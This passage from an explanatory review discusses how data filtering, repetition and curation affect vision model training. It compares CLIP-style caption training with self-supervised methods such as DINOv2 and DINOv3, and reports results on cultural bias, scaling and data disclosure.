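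To predict where such reversals occur, the group adapted the power law for error. They ranked the pairs by how well picture and text matched, ignoring any words printed in the picture, and fitted a separate exponent b to each of the four best tenths of the pool. The best tenth had an exponent of 0.18 and the fourth-best 0.10, so error fell faster with the better pairs. They then let the exponent shrink with repetition:

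b on pass k = b·(1/2)^((k−1)/τ)

where τ is the number of further passes that halves it. Suppose τ is 4. The exponent for the best tenth starts at 0.18 and drops to 0.15, 0.13, 0.11 and, on the fifth pass, 0.09. At that point a fresh pair from the fourth tenth, at 0.10, is worth more than another look at one of the best. The measured values crossed at about the same place, after the fourth pass.

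The formula predicts that ImageNet accuracy is highest when training uses the best 10% of the pool for runs of up to 100 million presentations, 20% for runs of up to 350 million, and 30% for longer runs. Actual runs of 32 million and 640 million presentations matched these predictions.

The same work offers an explanation for why, in the LAION experiments, about 38 passes through 80 million pairs did harm but repeating 400 million pairs nearly as often did not. In contrastive training, the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the number of pairs. By the group's reasoning, a set five times as large therefore has a half-life τ five times as long. With this adjustment, their formula predicted the errors of the LAION networks well. They are unsure whether the other fitted values would hold in a pool 100 times larger, so the recommended percentages should not be applied to billions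 of pairs.

### What a filter for quality removes

Wang and colleagues measured whether filtering removes some parts of the world more than others, which neither of these studies did. They compared three sets of 5 billion pairs: a random sample of English pairs, the English pairs that OpenAI's CLIP network scored as the best matches, and the pairs chosen by a classifier they had trained on their own multilingual web data. The table shows the Large network's error in per cent after 30 billion presentations, or six passes through each set.

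| Test | Random English pairs | CLIP filter | Classifier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 24.3 | 23.9 | 26.5 |
| Average of 15 Western tests | 23.2 | 22.1 | 23.4 |
| Dollar Street, naming the item | 49.4 | 51.4 | 47.1 |
| Dollar Street, placing the photograph | 72.5 | 82.8 | 87.8 |
| Average of 6 cultural tests | 49.5 | 55.0 | 61.8 |

CLIP filtering lowered error by 1.1 points on the Western tests and raised it by 5.5 points on the cultural ones. Longer training made this trade-off worse. After 1 billion presentations, filtering had lowered error by 3.4 points on the Western tests and raised it by only 0.8 points on the cultural ones, so a short trial would have missed most of the increase in error on the cultural tests.

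A likely reason is that CLIP gives high scores to images and captions like those it was trained on, which were mostly English. But filtering with an in-house classifier did even more damage on average, so CLIP's training data can't be the only cause. Networks trained on the images this classifier selected were much worse at identifying where Dollar Street photographs were taken, but slightly better at naming the items in them. Filtering seems to have removed more information about where pictures were taken than about what they show.

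Restricting the data to English had a large effect even without a quality filter. A Large network trained on 10 billion pairs in all languages had an ImageNet error of 30.9% after 33 billion presentations, while one trained on the random English sample had an error of 24.3% after 30 billion. The English-trained network was worse at identifying where Dollar Street photographs were taken, with an error of 72.5% against 63.9%. Training on 100 billion pairs instead of 10 billion made less difference, lowering the Large network's error by 1.2 points on ImageNet and 5.8 points on Dollar Street.

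### Curation for the whole web

In *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to train a network on languages from around the world without making it worse in English. The project's web page, Meta FAIR's *Meta CLIP 2* (2025), says that 60% of the web is not in English. Earlier multilingual versions of CLIP had done worse in English than networks trained on English alone, and nobody had a method for selecting image-text pairs in other languages.

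The group's method does not use a trained network to judge the data, which removes one way for an older network's preferences to enter it. The method compares captions with lists of concepts and limits how many pairs the most common concepts supply, so that rare ones make up more of the training data. Chuang and colleagues report that their Huge network scored 0.8 points higher on ImageNet than its English-only counterpart. It also set records on several multilingual tests, including 64.3% for finding captions on the 36-language test that Google used. The worldwide network was trained on 2.3 times as many image presentations, enough to add other languages without cutting back on English. The result is good evidence that a network can learn from the whole web without getting worse in English, but this took more computation.

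Research in 2026 has moved towards filters that remove less or examine pairs in more detail. *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) first keeps the 70% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores, a much larger share than LAION kept. It then replaces individual phrases in each caption and measures whether the match with the picture gets worse. Pairs where the exact wording matters rank highest, and the method keeps the top-ranked pairs, up to half the size of the original collection. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) proposes a network that repeatedly filters its own training pairs, in order to separate the benefit of a filtering network with more knowledge from the benefit of making better use of the same data.

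The largest reported gain comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation and so has a commercial interest in the result. Its *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that curation alone raised the average score of models that answer questions about pictures by 11.7 points across 20 tests, with the same network design and computation. Each model began with a ready-made image encoder, and the training set held only about 10 million examples, so the result provides little evidence about the value of billions of images.

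The headline figure covers 20 tests, 11 of which had guided the company's curation choices. Scores on those 11 rose by an average of 15.4 points. Most of that gain came from four tests of locating things in a picture, and the other seven rose by an average of 4.8 points. All nine tests that had not guided the curation also improved, by an average of 7.2 points. That is still a substantial gain, but the company had also added artificially generated examples, so it cannot be attributed to filtering alone.

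### What laboratories disclose

Outsiders can rarely check such results on the data behind a leading laboratory's models. Wang and colleagues say Google's policy on proprietary assets prevents them from releasing WebLI-100B, its metadata or the programs that built it, though they publish the share of each language and describe the filters in general terms. DatologyAI complains that research on vision-language models usually describes the training mixture only as some number of "billion image–text pairs". The company benefits from drawing attention to data, but its complaint also applies to Google's JFT collections and OpenAI's original CLIP data.

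Some recent work is more open about its data. *TuringViT* (2026), which describes a new image encoder, lists DataComp's 1.4 billion pairs and LAION's English collection among its sources and explains how the images were filtered before new captions were generated for them.

Wang and colleagues suggest that other researchers could rebuild a collection like theirs because every pair came from a public web page, but web pages move or disappear. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) had Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, design filters for the smallest DataComp pool. By then, three years after the pool's release, dead links had reduced it from 12.8 million pairs to 8.77 million.

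## Learning from the same images without labels

Adding labelled images to a training set adds both pictures and labels, so a higher score doesn't show which of the two helped. Self-supervised learning uses only the pictures and makes the training task out of them. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) lists the best linear-probe accuracies on ImageNet by year. In 2018, features learned from hashtags reached 83.6%, while self-supervised features reached 38.2%. By 2025, the best network trained on captions reached 89.3% and the best self-supervised one 88.4%.

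The linear probe trains on ImageNet's 1.28 million labels, so "without labels" applies only to the pretraining. The networks in the list also differ in size, design and training images. Experiments must use the same images to separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the images.

### Two ways to make a task from a picture

One method hides part of a picture and trains the network to fill it in. Meta's Xray-Visual networks began their training this way. A common version, the masked autoencoder, works as follows:

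1. The program cuts the picture into patches and hides most of them, often three quarters. Of 196 patches, 49 stay visible.
2. A vision transformer, the encoder, processes the visible patches.
3. A smaller network, the decoder, uses the encoder's output to predict the pixels of each hidden patch.
4. The loss is the average squared difference between the predicted and the real pixel values. After training, researchers discard the decoder and keep the encoder.

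Filling in half of a dog's face requires some information about dogs. But the loss also falls when the network accurately predicts the texture of the grass, which is of little use for naming objects. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) tested a masked autoencoder trained on ImageNet's pictures. A linear probe on its features reached 76.6% accuracy, but labelling each picture by its nearest neighbours reached only 49.4%. Such features usually need fine-tuning before they work well.

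The other method is self-distillation. As in ordinary distillation, a student network learns to match a teacher network's outputs, but the teacher also starts out untrained.

1. The program cuts several crops from one picture and alters their colours and sharpness at random. The teacher receives only large crops, and the student receives both large and small ones.
2. Each network scores its crop against a long list of categories that have no names, 128,000 of them in DINOv2. The program turns the scores into probabilities.
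3. The loss is the cross-entropy −Σ p_t log p_s, where p_t are the teacher's probabilities for one crop and p_s the student's for another.
4. The update changes only the student's weights. The teacher's weights then move a small step towards the student's, 0.1% of the way in DINOv3.

Suppose there are three categories, and the teacher outputs 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 while the student outputs 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is 0.89, and its derivatives with respect to the student's scores are −0.2, +0.1 and +0.1. The calculation is the same as with a label, except that the target comes from the teacher. A crop of a dog's ear and a crop of its whole body must produce similar outputs, so the network has to learn what they have in common.

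Both networks could satisfy the loss by giving the same output for every picture. To prevent this, the program adjusts the teacher's probabilities so that each batch uses all the categories roughly equally. Like the first method, DINOv2 also hides some of the student's patches, but it trains the student to match the teacher's output for those patches instead of predicting their pixels. Training without hidden patches lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 85.8% to 85.3% and a score for assigning pixels to objects from 47.1 to 44.2.

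### Photographs that nobody had selected

Most early self-supervised networks trained on ImageNet with the labels removed. The images still reflected human choices, because people had chosen the categories and found a similar number of clear pictures for each. For example, ImageNet's contest set has about 1,300 pictures each for "baseball" and "guenon", a kind of monkey. In the Flickr collection YFCC100M, 256,758 photographs have the tag "baseball" and 226 have "guenon".

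Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Pre-Training of Image Features on Non-Curated Data*, measured how much this selection mattered. They used two existing methods, RotNet and DeepCluster. RotNet turns each picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the network to identify the angle. DeepCluster sorts the pictures into groups according to the network's current features, trains the network to predict each picture's group, then sorts them again. Their own method, DeeperCluster, combines the two and uses 320,000 groups. The table gives the accuracy of linear classifiers in per cent.

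| Method | Pretraining images | ImageNet | Places (scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on labels | ImageNet, 1.28 million | 70.2 | 45.9 |
| DeepCluster | ImageNet, 1.28 million | 48.4 | 37.9 |
| DeepCluster | Flickr, 1.3 million at random | 34.1 | 35.4 |
| RotNet | ImageNet, 1.28 million | 32.7 | 32.6 |
| RotNet | Flickr, 96 million | 33.0 | 35.5 |
| DeeperCluster | Flickr, 96 million | 45.6 | 42.1 |

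DeepCluster scored 14 points lower on ImageNet when it was trained on about the same number of unselected photographs instead of ImageNet's own images. It groups pictures by how they resemble one another, so it forms poor groups when a few subjects are very common in the collection. RotNet, which learns from each picture separately, hardly changed, but its features were weak to begin with.

DeeperCluster improved as the number of training photographs grew from 1 million to 96 million. On PASCAL's objects, it needed between 4 and 20 million Flickr photographs to match the result it got when trained on ImageNet. By that measure, even without using labels, each image that people had selected for ImageNet was worth between 3 and 16 unselected photographs.

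### How DINOv2 and DINOv3 selected their images

Oquab and colleagues started with 1.2 billion pictures from web pages and looked for those that resembled pictures in existing research data sets. A self-supervised network turned every picture into a vector. For each picture in a large data set such as ImageNet, the program retrieved the closest web pictures, typically four. For small data sets such as Caltech-101, it grouped the web pictures and sampled from the groups that matched. The researchers selected 142 million images this way, without using captions.

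People's earlier choices nonetheless shaped the collection. According to the breakdown of its sources, 112 million of the 142 million images, or 79%, either come from the full ImageNet or were found by searching for images similar to ImageNet's.

For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues began with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. They sorted these into groups at five levels, from 200 million small groups to 25,000 large ones, and sampled evenly across them to get 1.689 billion images. They added images retrieved because they resembled those in research data sets, as in DINOv2, and some of the research sets themselves. A tenth of the training batches contained only images from the ImageNet contest set. Training ran for a million steps of 4,096 images each, so it went through that set about 320 times.

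Both groups compared selected and unselected images in shorter runs. The table gives linear-probe accuracy in per cent. The two projects used different networks, so only rows from the same project are comparable.

| Project | Pretraining images | ImageNet | Species of plants and animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 142 million web images at random | 83.3 | 76.4 |
| DINOv2 | Full ImageNet, 14 million | 85.9 | 85.6 |
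| DINOv2 | 142 million selected | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| DINOv3 | Unselected Instagram images | 84.8 | 70.1 |
| DINOv3 | Balanced by grouping | 85.4 | 81.3 |
| DINOv3 | Retrieved by resemblance | 86.7 | 86.0 |
| DINOv3 | Final mixture | 87.2 | 87.0 |

Selection mattered much more for species than for ImageNet's categories. The number of images in DINOv2's selected set contributed little to either of its results in the table, since training on the full ImageNet, with a tenth as many pictures, worked as well on ImageNet and nearly as well on species. But unselected images gave the best score in the DINOv2 experiment for assigning pixels to objects, 48.5 against 47.7 for the selected ones.

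After full training, DINOv2's largest network reached 86.5% on ImageNet. A network trained on about 2 billion captioned images from LAION reached 86.2%, and Singh and colleagues' network, trained on 3.6 billion hashtagged photographs, reached 85.7%. DINOv2 was well ahead of the LAION network at recognising species (85.7% against 76.0%) but behind it at recognising scenes (67.5% against 69.8%).

DINOv3 scored 88.4% on ImageNet, just below Google's SigLIP 2 (89.1%) and Meta's Perception Encoder (89.3%), which were both trained on captions. Perception Encoder's training used 86 billion image presentations, about twenty times as many as DINOv3's main training phase. On assigning pixels to objects, DINOv3 scored 55.9, against 42.7 for SigLIP 2 and 38.9 for Perception Encoder. But DINOv3's network has 6.7 billion parameters, several times more than either of the others, so training without captions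 may not explain its whole lead.

Siméoni and colleagues found that longer training kept raising accuracy on ImageNet, but after about 200,000 steps the network got worse at assigning pixels to objects, because features from unrelated patches became too similar. They corrected this by adding a loss that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the network.

### The same two billion images with and without text

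DINOv3 and Perception Encoder differ in their training images as well as their training methods. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) kept the images the same. Using 2 billion image-text pairs from Meta's MetaCLIP collection, they trained one series of networks with CLIP's method, on images and text, and another with DINOv2's method, on the images alone. Each series had networks of five sizes, and each network trained for one pass through the data.

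The researchers mainly tested the networks on answering questions about pictures. They froze each network, connected it to the same language model, and trained that model on the same questions and answers. They used 16 tests in four groups of four. The table shows the average for all 16 tests and for two of the groups, one on reading text and charts and the other on visual questions such as where objects are relative to one another.

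| Parameters | All tests, images only | All tests, with text | Reading, images only | Reading, with text | Visual, images only | Visual, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 49.0 | 52.3 | 23.3 | 36.5 | 55.6 | 54.2 |
| 2 billion | 50.8 | 53.0 | 26.8 | 36.1 | 56.4 | 55.0 |
| 3 billion | 51.7 | 53.2 | 28.3 | 36.8 | 58.7 | 55.4 |
| 5 billion | 52.8 | 52.5 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 59.8 | 54.8 |
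| 7 billion | 53.9 | 53.0 | 31.4 | 35.3 | 61.5 | 55.4 |

With 1 billion parameters, the networks trained with text scored 3.3 points higher on average than those trained on images alone, and nearly all of that lead came from reading. The networks trained on images alone kept improving with size and were slightly ahead from 5 billion parameters onward, while those trained with text stopped improving. In the other two groups, which cover general and factual questions, the largest networks of each kind scored within about a point of each other.

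The networks trained on the same images, but differences in method make the comparison less fair. CLIP used batches of 32,768 images and DINOv2 used 3,072, so the networks trained on images alone received more than ten times as many updates. They also processed several crops of each image, which takes more computation. CLIP networks normally train for much longer than 2 billion image presentations, so their early plateau may be partly due to the short run.

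Fan and colleagues then trained the largest image-only network for up to 8 billion image presentations. Its average score rose from 53.9 to 55.2 and its reading score from 31.4 to 39.4. The collection held only 2 billion images, so these gains came from showing the network the same images repeatedly. But its score for assigning pixels to objects fell from 49.1 to 42.1, a kind of decline that Siméoni and colleagues later corrected.

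The improvement in reading is surprising because the network saw text only within pictures. The researchers attribute it to the signs, labels and diagrams that many web pictures contain. To test this, they used a small vision-language model to select either pictures with readable text (50.3% of the collection) or only charts, tables and documents (1.3%). They then trained networks with 2 billion parameters on each selection, again for 2 billion presentations.

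| Training images | Reading | General questions | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, images only | 26.8 | 72.8 | 50.8 |
| 50.3% with readable text, images only | 33.2 | 73.0 | 53.4 |
| 1.3% with charts, tables or documents, images only | 40.4 | 70.7 | 53.7 |
| All, with captions | 36.1 | 72.2 | 53.0 |

A network learned more about reading from about 26 million filtered pictures, repeated some 77 times, than another did from 2 billion pictures with captions. At 1 billion parameters, the same filter raised the reading score to 34.5, still 2 points below that of the network trained with captions. Fan and colleagues didn't train a CLIP network on the filtered pictures, and such a network might have scored higher still.

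Masked autoencoders, a different training method, also improved with size when trained on the 2 billion images. At 5 billion parameters, they scored 32.7 on reading, above self-distillation's 30.2, but their average score was lower. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained on the ImageNet contest set instead. Networks with 1 to 5 billion parameters then all averaged about 46, so larger networks helped only when the set of pictures was large and varied.

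Language also played a part in choosing the pictures. MetaCLIP selects its pairs by their captions, and the model used to filter for charts had learned from text. The experiment shows that a large network can do without captions during training, but it doesn't test whether pictures chosen without using captions would have worked as well.

### Fewer images, repeated more often

In *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026) asked whether self-distillation needs so many different pictures. They trained transformers on random subsets of seven image collections, using a method that DINOv2 builds on, and compared networks that had been shown the same number of images, counting repeats. They scored the features by labelling test pictures according to their nearest neighbours, and ran a second test with a linear classifier.

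The clearest result came from Maxar, a collection of 51 million satellite images. A network shown 200 million images, counting repeats, could make about four passes through the whole collection or 267 through a random 1.5% of it. Training on the 1.5% gave an average accuracy of 92.2%, 3.11 points higher than training on the whole collection. With the linear classifier, the lead was only 0.76 points. Small subsets also gave accuracy about a point higher than the full set for another satellite collection and for video frames from head-mounted cameras.

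ImageNet gave the opposite result. Using only half of it lowered accuracy by 4.65 points at 100 million presentations, although it raised accuracy by 0.93 points at 20 million. The size of the subset hardly mattered for one collection of driving scenes. For a selection of 15 million Flickr photographs, any subset with at least a quarter of the images did about equally well at 400 million presentations.

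Redundancy explains part of this pattern. Satellites photograph the same places in different seasons and weather, so a random 1.5% of the images still covers most kinds of scene. ImageNet's pictures show many different objects, and discarding half of them loses some of that variety. But redundancy can't explain why the whole Maxar collection did worse. If the other 98.5% duplicated the subset, training on those images should have worked as well as repeating the subset.

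Barseghyan and colleagues suggest that a subset may leave out unhelpful pictures, but a random subset leaves out helpful pictures in the same proportion. Deliberately removing near-duplicates didn't produce a lasting advantage. At 100 million presentations, a subset chosen for variety scored slightly below the full collection, while a random subset of the same size still scored above it.

They also proposed a formula for accuracy that allows a smaller set to win:

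accuracy = L − A/C^α − D·[log(1 + U)]^β·[log(1 + R)]^γ

where C is the number of presentations and U the number of different images, both in millions, and R is the number of passes. L, A, D and the exponents are constants fitted to each collection. If β and γ were both 1, the product of logarithms would be 3.1 for the Maxar subset and 6.3 for the full collection, so the full collection would lose twice as much accuracy to this term. When the researchers fitted the formula to runs of up to 50 million presentations and used it to predict longer ones, it beat three older formulas on three collections. On ImageNet its predictions were off by 9.5 points on average, against 5.1 for the simplest alternative.

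Each result comes from a single training run. Most of the networks were the same modest size, though the Maxar advantage also appeared with a smaller network, a larger one and DINOv2's method. Pictures in a smaller subset were always repeated more often, so the experiments can't separate the benefit of repetition from the effect of which pictures were kept.

The study provides no direct evidence about training on labels. In self-distillation, the target for a picture changes as the teacher changes, whereas a label stays the same on every pass and is therefore easier to memorise. Zhai and colleagues found that repeating 30 million labelled JFT images eventually lowered accuracy. Repetition might do less harm with a satellite collection than with JFT, but this would have to be tested with labels.

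### What labels and text still supply

A self-supervised network can place pictures of wolves near one another without producing the word "wolf". To work as a classifier, it needs labelled examples or a connection to text. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that training on images alone therefore cannot provide zero-shot classification, which CLIP can do as soon as its training ends. Siméoni and colleagues added this ability to a smaller version of DINOv3 by using captions to train a text encoder to match the network's output.

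Labels also control which distinctions a network learns. Suppose a farm wants to sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. The labels "ripe" and "unripe" make colour important, but self-distillation alters colours at random and trains the network to give the same answer anyway, which pushes it to ignore the difference. Designers of self-supervised methods have some control through the alterations and pictures they choose. In the Maxar experiments, dropping the changes to colour and sharpness lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 89.1% at 100 million presentations. But these choices specify a distinction much less precisely than labels do.

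Supporters of training on images alone argue that text leaves too much out. Oquab and colleagues point out that a caption only approximates what a picture contains, and rarely describes where each thing is or how far away it is. DINOv3's large lead in assigning pixels to objects supports this argument. Fan and colleagues go further, arguing that computer vision should continue to reduce supervision, including language, because their image-only networks gained more from added size and training than networks trained with text.

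The strongest evidence for training with captions comes from tasks that involve reading text in images. DINOv3, which trained without captions, recognised 87.5% of German traffic signs, while Perception Encoder, which trained with them, recognised 94.8%. On a test of company logos, the scores were 86.3% and 99.0%. Siméoni and colleagues say that training without accompanying text makes it much harder for a network to connect the shapes of letters with their meaning. Fan and colleagues' results with filtered pictures suggest that a shortage of training images containing text also contributes, and their result for charts shows that the gap can close without captions. Neither group trained networks with and without captions on the same text-rich pictures, so the size of each effect is unknown.

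Scientific images such as tissue slides and satellite images seldom come with captions, and only specialists can label them reliably. Self-supervised pretraining lets researchers train a network on all of these images and have specialists label only the few examples that need labels.
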